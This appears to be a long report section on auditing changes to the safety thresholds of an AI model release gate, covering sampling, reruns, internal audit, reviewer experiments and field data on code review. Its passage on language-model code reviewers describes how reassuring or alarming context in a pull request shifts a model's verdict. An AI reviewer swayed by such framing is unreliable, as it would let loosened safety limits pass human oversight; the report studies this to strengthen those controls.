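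To test whether the list of changes is complete, an auditor can take the configuration from the first day of the period, apply every listed change in order, and compare the result with the configuration on the last day. If they differ, the list is incomplete. A match is weaker evidence, because someone could have made an unlisted change and later reversed it. The auditor therefore also needs to know that the branch's history was protected against rewriting throughout the period.

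If a team also reports that it made no changes to the gate all year, GAO allows auditors to skip operating tests of change controls, but only after they have confirmed the claim. A quick first check would be to compare the limits in the first and last release records.

### Matching changes to approvals and tickets

With a complete list of merged changes, the auditor can look for each change's approval and ticket, and so find changes that were never approved. An auditor who starts from the tickets can check whether the company implemented what it had approved, but will miss any change that has no ticket.

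For each of the 12 changes, the auditor would record who wrote it, who approved it, whether the approver had authority over the gate, and whether the approval came before the merge and covered the final version. The ticket should also describe the change. If the ticket for the engineer's move to 5% says only "update dependencies", the change would pass a check that looks only for a ticket and an approval, but comparing the ticket with the changed lines would reveal a threshold edit that nobody requested. FISCAM supports this comparison because its criteria include whether the records let an auditor trace source code back to the design and requirements of the authorized change.

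Auditors need to treat emergency changes separately because approval may legitimately come after the change. Under FISCAM, the company should apply its usual review, testing and approval shortly after the change, and periodically review the logs of emergency changes. For a release gate, the review of the change needs to happen before the next model release. If the company raised the threshold on Monday to end an outage, released a model on Tuesday and reviewed the change on Thursday, the records may satisfy an ordinary policy even though the review came too late for that model.

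A missing approval is a deviation, GAO's term for a control that differs from what the auditor expected. It becomes a deficiency if the control can't prevent errors, or detect and correct them, in time. Before calling it a deficiency, the auditor looks for another control that may have compensated. Suppose an administrator merged one of the 12 changes without review, but an independent comparison flagged it the next morning and the safety team reversed it. The auditor would still report the missing approval, but could conclude that the company caught the change in time, though only with evidence that the comparison ran and that someone received the result and acted on it.

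### Rerunning the gate and testing its defenses

A gate can make the wrong decision even when its approval records are in order. The auditor can check the decisions directly by rerunning the gate on the stored results of a past evaluation. Auditors call this reperformance, and FISCAM lists several ways to do it with software, including processing the company's real data through an identical copy of the program that the auditor controls.

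A rerun is most useful when the auditor tries two sets of limits. Suppose the company released the candidate that scored 3.4% in the running example. The auditor first runs the gate with the configuration named in the release record, which has a limit of 5%. The gate passes the model, confirming that the record matches the decision. The auditor then uses the last limits that had an independently checked justification. At 2%, the gate blocks the model. The model therefore passed only because the limit was raised, and the company needs to justify that change.

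Since a strong candidate passes both runs, the auditor should add invented scores above and below each limit. Reusing stored scores can't reveal a looser scoring rule, because the rule has already affected them. To detect one, the auditor has to rescore the stored answers under the old and new rules. If a judge model does the scoring, its grades may vary slightly between runs, so a small difference may not come from the rule change.

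The most direct way to test the review process is for the auditor to submit a threshold change, with authorization from the company's leadership. The auditor can try to merge the change without approval to see whether the platform blocks it, or send it through ordinary review to see whether the reviewer objects. The plan should name someone who can stop the test, prevent any release while the test is under way, and specify how to remove the change afterwards. Testing the platform in a repository that copies the real one's rules is safer, but the auditor then has to confirm that the two sets of rules match.

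An auditor can learn a lot from one trial of a platform setting, which behaves the same way each time, but very little from one trial of reviewers. If reviewers objected to 4 of 10 test changes, the 95% confidence interval for their true objection rate would run from about 12% to 74%. Repeating the test would narrow that range, but reviewers who learn about it will probably read threshold changes more carefully for a while. Experiments with many reviewers are a better way to estimate the rate.

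### What a sample can show

Auditors rarely read every change in a busy repository. Suppose the company merged 400 changes in a year, one of which was the quiet move to 5%, and the auditor draws a random sample of 25. The probability that the sample includes the bad change is

25 / 400 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

In about 15 of every 16 such audits, the auditor would miss the change. To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would need to sample 380 of the 400 changes.

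A sample of 25 with no exceptions does support a conclusion, but about the general rate of exceptions. The usual upper limit is the exception rate *p* at which a clean sample of 25 would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113.

The auditor can thus say with 95% confidence that no more than about 11% of changes lacked a proper approval. In a population of 400, that could be as many as about 44 changes. That might be acceptable when auditing whether engineers generally follow the process. GAO has auditors set a tolerable rate of deviation in advance, the highest rate they would accept without changing their view of the risk. For changes to a gate's thresholds, a tolerable rate above zero is hard to defend, because a single loosened limit can let a bad model through.

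If only 12 of the 400 changes touched gate files, the auditor can read all 12, which eliminates sampling error for gate changes. A random sample of 25 from the full 400 would contain fewer than one gate change on average, and about 46% of such samples would contain none. The auditor should therefore separate out the gate changes and sample only from the remaining 388.

Common sampling guidance can give poor results even for the smaller group. FISCAM's table for controls that operate infrequently suggests testing two to four items for a monthly control, which has 12 items a year. Testing that many of the 12 gate changes would give a 17% to 33% chance of including the bad one. The manual allows for judgment, and elsewhere it lets auditors test every item when a control operates rarely. It also notes that software can check a whole population for deviations. A script could match all 400 changes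 to their approvals, and the auditor could then read the 12 that affect the gate.

### An approved loosening can pass the audit

Reading every change doesn't help if the auditor asks too little about each one. Suppose a colleague approved the engineer's pull request after looking mainly at the library update, and the ticket mentioned only that update.

| Auditor's question | Answer for the move to 5% |
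|---|---|
| Did the change arrive through a pull request? | Yes |
| Did someone other than the author approve it? | Yes |
| Did the approval cover the final version? | Yes |
| Is there a ticket? | Yes |
| Does the ticket mention the threshold? | No |
| Does any evidence support 5% as the new limit? | No |

An auditor who stopped after the fourth question would report no exceptions. Many audits of change control focus on whether approvals exist, since an auditor can check this quickly without knowing anything about language models. The last two questions take longer, and the last one requires someone who understands the evaluation.

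FISCAM gives auditors grounds for asking these questions. It treats a control as deficient in operation if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively, even when every signature is in place. If the approver had never worked with the safety evaluation and couldn't explain the new limit, the auditor could report that the review had failed. A year without a harmful release wouldn't disprove this finding, since it might only mean that every candidate was good. The PCAOB applies the same reasoning to financial audits, where auditors can't infer that a control is effective from finding no errors in the accounts.

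The case is harder if the ticket openly proposes 5%, gives a commercial deadline as the reason, and carries the signature of a senior manager with the authority to approve it. The auditor can report that no safety evidence supports the number, but someone above that manager has to decide what to do about it. AS 2201 requires auditors to address the risk that management will override controls, and the PCAOB suggests that closer oversight by the board's audit committee may help address that risk in a small company.

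### The chance of catching the change

The parts of the problem can be combined in a short calculation. Let *b* be the chance that the company enforces review for a given change, *r* the chance that the reviewer objects to the loosening, and *m* the chance that a detective check flags the change before the release. Review stops the change with probability *b* × *r*. The change reaches the release only if review fails to stop it and the check also misses it, so the probability *P* of catching it in time is

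P = 1 − (1 − b·r)(1 − m).

If we assume *b* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.4, review alone catches 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, or 38% of such changes. If a detective check flags 90% of the rest, *P* rises to 1 − 0.62 × 0.1, or about 0.94. The table keeps *b* at 0.95 and varies *r* and the share that the detective check flags.

| Chance that the reviewer objects (r) | No detective check (m = 0) | m = 0.5 | m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
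| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Without a detective check, closing the remaining gaps in enforcement would raise *b* from 0.95 to 1 but increase *P* only from 0.38 to 0.40. Doubling *r* instead would increase *P* to 0.76. Yet audits of change control mostly measure *b*, because approvals leave records and a reviewer's attention doesn't. The measured *b* may also be too high for changes that someone wants to hide, because it comes mainly from honest changes and a person hiding one would look for the cases in which review is weakest.

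The formula also assumes that the detective check is independent of the review, so that it is equally likely to flag a loosening whether the change skipped review or a reviewer approved it. A comparison with the approved register doesn't satisfy this assumption if the register takes its new values from approvals. Consider 1,000 attempts to loosen the limit, with the same values as before:

- In 950 attempts, the company enforces review. Reviewers object to 380 and approve 570.
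- In the other 50, the change skips review, and the comparison flags 45 of them.
- The comparison flags none of the 570 approved changes, because each one has also updated the register.

The company catches 425 attempts, or 43%, instead of the 94% the formula gives. The comparison is still worthwhile because it finds nearly all the changes that skipped review, but it can't correct a reviewer's mistake. A check that can do so needs its own source for the right answer. One option is the test of invented scores described earlier, if a separate team owns the expected decisions. Another is to have someone outside the original review read every difference in the gate configuration since the last release.

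### How often audits and releases happen

The formula counts a detective check only if it works before the release, which most audits don't do. Gomez and colleagues cite data from the research group Epoch AI showing major model releases about 110 days apart. At that rate, an annual audit would cover about three releases. If someone loosened a threshold at a random time between two releases, and the audit was on a random day of the year, the audit would fall between the edit and the next release about 15% of the time.

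Even that is optimistic, because an engineer has most reason to loosen a limit after a candidate has failed, shortly before the planned release. If the edit is made a week before release, an annual audit has about a 2% chance of falling in that week and a quarterly audit about 8%. A weekly automated check would run once in that time. These figures also assume that the audit takes a day, but a formal internal audit often takes several weeks. The 110 days is the interval between major models, but a gate can make decisions much more often. Maiorano's gate made 38 release decisions in four weeks.

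Annual audits can still establish which past releases depended on a loosened limit, and the company can then test or withdraw those models. People may also be less willing to hide a change if they expect someone to read it later. The PCAOB lets an auditor give an opinion on controls as of year-end with evidence from less than the full year. But the state of the controls in December matters little for a model released in March, so an auditor of a release gate needs evidence for each interval between releases.

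Gomez and colleagues compare four audit schedules for AI developers. Annual audits of high-risk areas are the professional norm, but their findings may go out of date before the next audit. They recommend semi-annual or quarterly audits after serious incidents or for the highest-risk areas, but warn that these take up a lot of safety and engineering teams' time. Rapid reviews of a single problem can finish in six to eight weeks. In continuous auditing, software collects evidence and tests controls all the time, which requires more investment and specialist skill.

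Continuous auditing seems clearly the best fit for a gate's thresholds. The evidence is already digital, the comparison is simple, and the result can arrive before the release. Gomez and colleagues mention the objection that automated audit tools need oversight of their own, in a chain that may never end. In practice, a company can end the chain with a member of the audit team, who could confirm before each major release that the tool ran and test whether it flags a known mismatch.

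### Internal audit at AI developers

The team that owns a gate's thresholds shouldn't be the only one testing its change control. Large companies usually have an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's risk management and reports to the board instead of senior management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers of the most advanced models should have one too. None of them appeared to have one, based on public information at the time.

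Much of the argument for internal audit is that a board's outside members work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they may not learn that a risk assessment is unreliable. With a release gate, executives could truthfully report that the new model passed every test, and the board would have no reason to ask whether the thresholds had changed. An internal auditor could report both that the model passed and that the thresholds had changed.

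Schuett proposes that internal auditors check whether a developer's evaluations are accurate, whether it runs the right ones, and whether it follows its own safety framework. Staff who want to release a model have an incentive to play down bad results or to comply with the framework only on paper. The auditors could attend meetings, conduct interviews and read documents. These methods would help with an open disagreement about a limit, but a threshold change in a routine pull request might never come up in a meeting.

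Gomez and colleagues address the gate more directly, listing release gates among the governance arrangements that internal audit could review, along with board oversight and the power to override controls. Their example audit tests include checking the history of training code, configuration files and pipelines for unauthorized or undocumented changes. The stated purpose is to find vulnerabilities and backdoors. Raising a threshold from 2% to 5% is neither, so an auditor would have to look for threshold changes specifically. Another test compares actual release decisions with the numerical limits in a company's statement of acceptable risk. If the board had approved a 2% limit there, this test would reveal that a release at 3.4% exceeded it, even if the gate's configuration and register both listed 5%.

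Classifying change control as part of governance affects how often it would be audited. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits best suited to governance, because decision rights and oversight structures change slowly. The rule about who can approve a release may change slowly too, but a threshold file can change several times a month. It would make sense to audit who has authority over the gate annually and check the gate's configuration continuously.

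Auditors would also need access to the repository. Gomez and colleagues classify change histories as technical information, their most sensitive category, which also includes model weights. Companies may be reluctant to share this category with outsiders. Without repository access, an auditor can assess how the change process is designed but has much less evidence of how it operates. A gate's configuration is far less dangerous to share than model weights, so a company could grant access to it separately.

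The paper favors having an employee lead the audit function and bring in outside specialists. Employees can work inside the company's security perimeter, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. Auditors recruited from the company's safety team may end up auditing controls they designed, so the paper recommends a cooling-off period. For financial audits, the PCAOB says an auditor should not use the work of someone with little objectivity, however competent that person is.

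Both papers are proposals, and neither reports results from an AI developer that has tried internal audit. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. He also notes that audits can delay releases, that senior managers can find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. This shortage of expertise is especially relevant to threshold changes, because an auditor without knowledge of evaluations could confirm that all 12 changes had approvals and still be unable to tell a sound recalibration from a loosening.

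Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers, although this is not one of its usual roles. A colleague who notices the 5% limit after the merge may not want to accuse the engineer or argue with a manager who is waiting for the release. An auditor who reports to the board could hear the concern in confidence and compare the limit with its history the same day.

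## Experiments on whether reviewers notice a bad change

Audits rarely measure how often reviewers object to a loosened limit, though the chance of catching one depends heavily on it. Researchers have estimated something similar by planting faults in code and counting the reviewers who report them. In the five experiments on people described here, developers volunteered online and reviewed a short change in Java, using a browser tool that resembled ordinary review software. They didn't know which faults the researchers had planted. Alberto Bacchelli co-authored all five papers, so the experiments may share weaknesses.

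### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

Reviewers are much better at catching a fault that matches a well-known pattern. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The code had two versions, each with a fault caused by failing to check input. One built a database query directly from user input, which allows SQL injection, an attack described in textbooks. The other accepted an amount without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

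Of the 80 people who reviewed the SQL version, 52 (65%) found the fault. Of the 66 who reviewed the version with the unchecked amount, only 14 did (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 33%). The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. On this second look, 13 of the remaining 28 people in the SQL group found it, but only 7 of the remaining 52 in the other group did.

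A threshold edit is more like the unchecked amount, because 0.05 doesn't match any familiar pattern of bad code. People who missed the unchecked amount most often said they weren't paying enough attention or were focused on other parts of the code. Eight of them had noticed a different bug that the researchers had also planted and mistook it for the vulnerability. A reviewer who finds a real problem in the library update might also stop before reaching the threshold.

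### Telling reviewers what to look for

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers notice security faults. Its 150 participants reviewed a 160-line feature for registering users of a web service, with two security faults. The code wrote email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be insecure. The MD5 fault is the closest in these experiments to a bad setting, because it consists of one constant, plainly named `HASH_ALGORITHM`.

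The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the password log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security issues, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security issues, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

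Reviewers given a short instruction detected MD5 roughly three times as often as those without it. The 95% intervals for the detection rate are about 9% to 39% without the instruction and 44% to 76% with it. The paper says in its headline that instructed reviewers were eight times as likely to find a fault, but eight is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in rates.

Because the assignment was random, the groups probably had similar knowledge of MD5. Many people in the first group must therefore have known that it was unsafe but not thought about it during the review. Three said that finding such a fault wasn't their job, and one of them assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. A product engineer who sees a changed threshold among forty other lines could similarly assume that the safety team has checked it.

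Neither checklist gave a significant benefit over the instruction alone, although the shorter one contained only relevant items. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. For MD5, the short checklist did 7 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from about 13 points worse to 28 points better.

A comment from an earlier reviewer can have the same effect as an instruction. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) ran an experiment with 85 developers in *Primers or Reminders?*. Of these, 38 reviewed a change that could crash in two places if it received an empty value, which reviewers rarely check for. When an earlier comment pointed out the first place, 13 of 21 developers found the second, compared with 2 of 17 without the comment. The odds ratio is about 12, but its 95% interval runs from 2 to 68, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

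The comment might have distracted people from other faults. Of the 21 people who saw it, 14 found a different kind of bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't see it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups are too small to rule out a real loss. The other 47 developers reviewed a second change, in which the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for, and the comment made no significant difference.

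### File order and test code

Many review tools list files alphabetically, and reviewers start with the first file in more than half of reviews, according to slides by Bacchelli (2022). A file's name can therefore affect how carefully people read it.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 participants to review five short files. In one file, the documentation promised a discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found this boundary error, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The difference of 25 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 6 to 43 points.

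Participants found the second fault, a missing command in another file, 52% of the time when that file came first and 43% when it came last. This difference is smaller but in the same direction, and could be due to chance. Finding one fault had no detectable effect on finding the other, which is some evidence against the idea that reviewers stop looking after their first discovery. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them nevertheless said that a fault's position had not affected whether they found it.

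The order also matters for tests. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) had 92 developers review changes with planted faults. Some saw the tests first, and others first saw the production code that the tests check. Those who started with the tests found 40% of the tests' bugs, compared with 17% for those who started with the production code. The two groups found similar shares of the bugs in the production code (28% and 33%), but the group that started with the tests found only 8% of the production code's maintainability problems, such as misleading names, compared with 21% for the other group.

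The researchers also surveyed 103 developers, and only 18 said they always or almost always started with the tests. Many comments described tests as less important than production code. However, *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini et al., 2018) found no relationship between being a test file and being prone to defects, so test files are not safer to skip.

The required test described earlier feeds invented scores to the gate, so an engineer who loosens the limit must also change an expected decision. But that change appears among the tests, where reviewers who began with the production code missed most of the planted bugs. A company that relies on this test should make sure a reviewer reads changes to expected decisions, for example by showing them at the top of the pull request.

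### Language models as reviewers

Companies also use language models to review pull requests, and the text around the code can change a model's verdict even when the code stays the same. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models samples of safe and vulnerable code in three programming languages. They varied only the context, using a reassuring and an alarming version of each kind:

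- the author, described as a principal security engineer or as a newly hired junior developer;
- the task, worded as confirming that the code meets security standards or as identifying threats;
- an earlier analysis, which had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable.

All eight models were susceptible. The paper measures susceptibility by how far detection and false alarms move between the two versions. Average susceptibility was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Most models flagged less code after reassuring context, but some flagged more when that context concerned the author or the earlier verdict. The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning, so a tool that lets a model reason about the code at length might be less susceptible.

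Faults that required reasoning about the code's meaning were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as faults with a recognizable surface pattern. A loosened threshold has no such pattern, so it would probably be among the more susceptible faults. It would also usually come with reassuring context, because a pull request shows the results of its automated checks, and a row of passes is much like an earlier verdict of "safe".

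Alarming context raised detection and false alarms by nearly the same amount, so the models got no better at telling safe code from vulnerable code. They often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual fault. False alarms also occur outside security. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports "systematic overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its requirements.

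False alarms matter more when the model reviews more changes. Suppose a model flags 50% of bad changes and 20% of good ones, and telling it to be more suspicious raises both rates by 30 percentage points. If it reviews only the year's 12 gate changes, one of which is bad, its chance of flagging the bad one rises from 50% to 80%, and the expected number of false alarms rises from about 2 to between 5 and 6. Those few extra false alarms are acceptable for a release gate. If it reviews all 400 of the company's changes with the same instruction, false alarms rise from about 80 to about 200, and people may start to ignore them. It makes sense, then, to use the more suspicious instruction only for gate files.

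Shahriar's experiment didn't separately test the effect of the author's description of a change, although popular review tools pass that description to the model. Direct evidence about such text is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes two studies. In one, the text accompanying a pull request biased models' reviews. In the other, misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on the most capable models. The second study used 100 samples, so it could have missed a modest effect. Comments inside the code may also affect models differently from a description outside it.

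According to *Trusting the Tool*, a third study found that separating the code from comments that nobody could verify protected a model's verdict better than telling the model to distrust them. For a threshold change, a company could first ask the model for a verdict on the old and new values alone. It could then show the model the author's reason and ask whether the linked evidence supports the new limit. A plain program should make the basic comparison between the two numbers, because it gives the same answer however the author describes the change.

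### From planted faults to a changed limit

None of these experiments had people review a changed release threshold. The most similar faults were the MD5 constant, which 21% of people found in an ordinary review, and the wrong boundary, which 36% found when it was in the last file. These rates make the 40% assumed earlier for *r*, the chance that a reviewer objects, look somewhat optimistic for a reviewer without special instructions. They don't establish the true value, because a threshold edit differs from both faults.

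A threshold edit is easier to catch in one way, because the reviewer sees 0.02 and 0.05 next to each other, marked as a change, and doesn't have to find the number in a long new feature. Reviewers at work also know their own code, whereas the code was new to the participants.

A reviewer who notices a changed threshold still has to judge whether the new number is right. In the experiments, a reviewer could tell that the code was wrong from the code itself, its documentation or general knowledge. The correct membership levels were in a comment just above the faulty line, and anyone could look up MD5. But nothing in the pull request shows that a limit of 5% is wrong, and it might be right after a switch to a harder test. To judge it, the reviewer needs to know what the evaluation measures, how recent models scored, and whether the test has changed. Even after being warned that something was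 wrong, most people who had missed the unchecked amount still couldn't find it. A general warning about threshold changes could likewise lead more reviewers to notice the new number without helping them judge it.

The experiments also counted a fault as found when the participant wrote a clear remark about it. Participants had no reason to withhold a remark, since they didn't know the author and no release depended on their approval. At work, a reviewer might notice the 5% limit, doubt it, and still approve it because the author is a trusted colleague with a deadline.

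It can help to divide *r* into stages. Suppose 90% of reviewers see the changed number, 30% of those realize that no evidence supports it, and 80% of those object. Then

r = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

If every reviewer saw the number, *r* would rise only to 0.24. If 70% of those who saw it could judge it, *r* would rise to about 0.50. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why making a threshold change more visible may achieve little unless reviewers also understand it.

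Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 study by Braz and colleagues, 150 provided usable reviews. Those who finished were probably more conscientious than average, which would make the detection rates too high. But the five-dollar charity donation for each participant gave them less reason to be careful than a real release would. The experiments on people also date from 2022 or earlier, when reviewers had much less help from AI tools.

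### Designing the review of a threshold change

The effect of file order is a reason to put threshold changes in their own pull requests, although none of these experiments tested this directly. If a pull request contains only the threshold change, the reviewer can't reach it tired at the end of a long list of files, and there is no library update to approve instead. A company can enforce this with a required check that fails when a pull request changes thresholds along with unrelated files. The check should still allow a new test set and its new threshold in the same pull request, since the two have to match.

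An automatic comment on the pull request could also remind the reviewer what to look for, as the earlier reviewer's comment did in Spadini and colleagues' experiment. It would be most useful if it stated the effect of the change as well as the old and new thresholds. In the running example, it could say that the current candidate scored 3.4%, so the gate blocks it at 2% but would allow it at 5%. A reviewer with little knowledge of the evaluation could understand that. But participants in these experiments did only one or two reviews each, so the results don't show whether a reminder still works after someone has seen it twenty times.

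A required reason gives the reviewer something to check if it includes evidence. For a recalibration, the form could require a link to the scores of several older models on the old and new tests. A missing link is much easier to spot than an unjustified number. The weak results for checklists suggest that a box to tick, like the one Fetch Rewards uses, would help less unless the reviewer has to open the evidence behind it. A persuasive reason might also make people less careful. Reassuring context had that effect on most of the models Shahriar and colleagues tested, but the experiments on people didn't test for this.

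The strongest case is for code-owner rules that name reviewers who run the safety evaluation, even if they are junior to the engineer who wants the change. Seniority appears to be a poor substitute for knowing the evaluation. Years of professional experience did not significantly predict who found the faults in either the 2022 security experiment or the file-order experiment. Among people told to look for security issues, those who dealt with security in their own work were more likely to find the MD5 fault, although no such factor was significant in the paper's fuller statistical model. Two security engineers who tried an early version of the task found both faults, though two people are very weak evidence.

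Adding a second ordinary reviewer would probably help less than telling a single reviewer to look for security issues. Reviewers given that instruction found MD5 61% of the time. If two ordinary reviewers each have a 21% chance of finding the fault and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.79², or about 38%. That estimate may be too high, because two reviewers who both know little about the evaluation are likely to miss the same things.

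A company could run its own experiment by randomly assigning engineers different versions of a pull request with a planted threshold change, in a copy of the repository that can't affect a release. To distinguish a 20% detection rate from a 60% one, it would need about 25 reviewers per group for the usual 80% chance of a significant result. Detecting a difference as large as the file-order effect would take about 60 per group. A large developer could find that many engineers, but probably not that many people qualified to approve the thresholds of a safety evaluation.

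## Field data on how changes are reviewed in practice

The volunteers in those experiments had a short change or two to review and no deadline. At work, people fit reviews in between other tasks, and some changes reach the main branch without anyone reading them. Studies of records from companies and public repositories indicate how large changes are, how quickly people approve them, and how many get a human review. None of these studies covered release thresholds separately, so applying their results to a gate takes some inference.

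### Review size and speed at Google

In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski and colleagues analyzed 9 million reviewed changes at Google, along with 12 interviews and 44 survey responses. The median change was 24 lines, and the median review took less than four hours. The median developer reviewed four changes a week. A reader's summary of the paper, *Notes on Paper "Modern Code Review"* (2019), adds that more than 10% of changes altered a single line and fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. Even very large changes averaged fewer than two reviewers.

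If the change from 2% to 5% had been its own pull request, it would have looked ordinary at Google. But reviewers who usually approve small changes within hours may not check the evidence for a new limit, and a one-line change doesn't show how much work that check takes.

Review logs record how long a review took, but not what the reviewer noticed. These figures also predate AI coding agents and come from a company with its own review tools and long experience using them.

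### Configuration errors at Facebook

Configuration changes are a closer comparison, because a threshold is a configuration value. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes Facebook's system for managing them. Thousands of engineers updated the site's configuration thousands of times a day, and their errors were a major source of outages. According to a digest of the paper on the website BestHub, 16% of high-impact incidents over three months were related to configuration management.

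That figure is a share of incidents, so it doesn't give the chance that any one change is bad. At 1,000 changes a day, there would be about 90,000 changes in three months, and even 100 incidents would be only one per 900 changes. Most configuration changes were evidently harmless, which may be one reason reviewers relax.

Facebook at first reviewed only some configuration changes and tested them by hand. BestHub's account of the company's engineering culture describes a move to mandatory review, restricted access and automated canary tests, which try a change on a few machines before it reaches the rest. People could still override the result. In one case, an engineer went ahead with a change that a canary test had rejected, and it caused crashes. Bad changes can also pass every check and reach all servers within seconds. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius*, a later account of Facebook's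 systems, explains how engineers recover when this happens.

A canary test detects problems such as crashes or overflowing logs, but a gate whose limit has been loosened to 5% runs normally and reports a pass. Facebook's incident count can also miss this kind of change, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed. A trial run would reveal the looser limit only if it included the invented scores described earlier.

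### Branch protection and vulnerabilities in public packages

If review and branch protection work, projects that use them should have fewer security faults. Researchers have tested this with OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that rates GitHub repositories from 0 to 10 on security practices. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier survey of 767,389 JavaScript packages and 191,158 Python packages that found gaps in the use of both review and branch protection.

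They then studied 2,422 packages with reported vulnerabilities and found that each additional point on the overall score went with about half a vulnerability more, the opposite of what they expected. This is probably because the packages were popular, averaging 72 million downloads, and widely used software attracts more people who look for faults. The sample excluded packages with no reported vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether good practices help a project avoid them altogether. The models based on individual practices explained at most 12% of the variation.

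Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the comparison with about 146,000 JavaScript packages and accounted for each project's age, size, popularity and number of contributions. They measured how many open vulnerabilities each project had, including those in its dependencies, and how quickly it updated those dependencies. This time, projects with higher overall scores had fewer open vulnerabilities. Code review and branch protection were among the practices most strongly associated with the outcomes, but the direction of the association varied by outcome. These outcomes probably reflect general upkeep as much as careful review.

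Scorecard also defines review broadly. If a repository doesn't require approval, the tool can still count recent changes as reviewed when someone other than the author merged them, even if that person never read the threshold file. These studies are weak evidence about release gates in either direction, because they measure whether a project has the controls and how many faults outsiders have reported, and neither figure would show a loosened threshold.

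### DORA on approval from outside the team

Many companies send changes to a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes for several teams. DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, found in its 2019 State of DevOps Report that approval from outside the team was associated with slower delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in service. DORA recommends review by colleagues, backed by automated tests and monitoring.

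DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Approvers far from the work may also not understand the changes. The report is based on a survey, so the association could partly run the other way, with organizations adding approvals in response to frequent outages.

The finding on speed probably applies to a gate, but the finding on failures doesn't. Suppose a team makes 100 changes in a year and 10 of them cause outages, a failure rate of 10%. An engineer then raises the gate's limit to 5%. The edit causes no outage, so the failure rate falls to 9.9% (10 in 101). The team also releases its next model sooner because the gate no longer blocks it. By both measures the team has improved, even if the new model helps with more harmful requests. A study that relied on these measures couldn't detect a benefit from outside approval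 of thresholds, however large it was.

The case for outside approval is stronger here than for ordinary code because the team gets so little feedback from its mistakes. A team that approves a faulty payment feature gets complaints from customers and has to fix it, so it has a reason to review carefully next time. But when the team approves a loose safety limit, it meets its deadline, and any harm comes later and mostly to other people.

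How disruptive a delay is depends on how many changes need the extra approval. A two-day wait for all 400 of a company's yearly changes would slow everyone down, but limiting it to the 12 that affect the gate would be much less disruptive, although one of them might hold up an important release. DORA advises organizations to flag high-risk changes for additional scrutiny and warns against treating all changes alike. It also keeps a role for senior sign-off when a decision trades time to market against business risk, as raising a safety limit to meet a launch date appears to do.

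DORA's point about people who don't understand the change is a good argument against sending threshold changes to a general change board. The approver should be outside the team that wants the release but know the evaluation well. Few people will meet both conditions, so a company would need at least one deputy to avoid long waits. Nobody appears to have measured whether such approvers catch more loosened limits than teammates do.

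### Review when AI writes most of the code

Most of these figures come from a time when people typed nearly all the code they submitted. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar reports from OpenAI and Google and puts the AI-written share of new code at 75% or more for all three companies. The companies produced these numbers themselves. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of human involvement, since an engineer may have specified a change in detail or barely looked at it.

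Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

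| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

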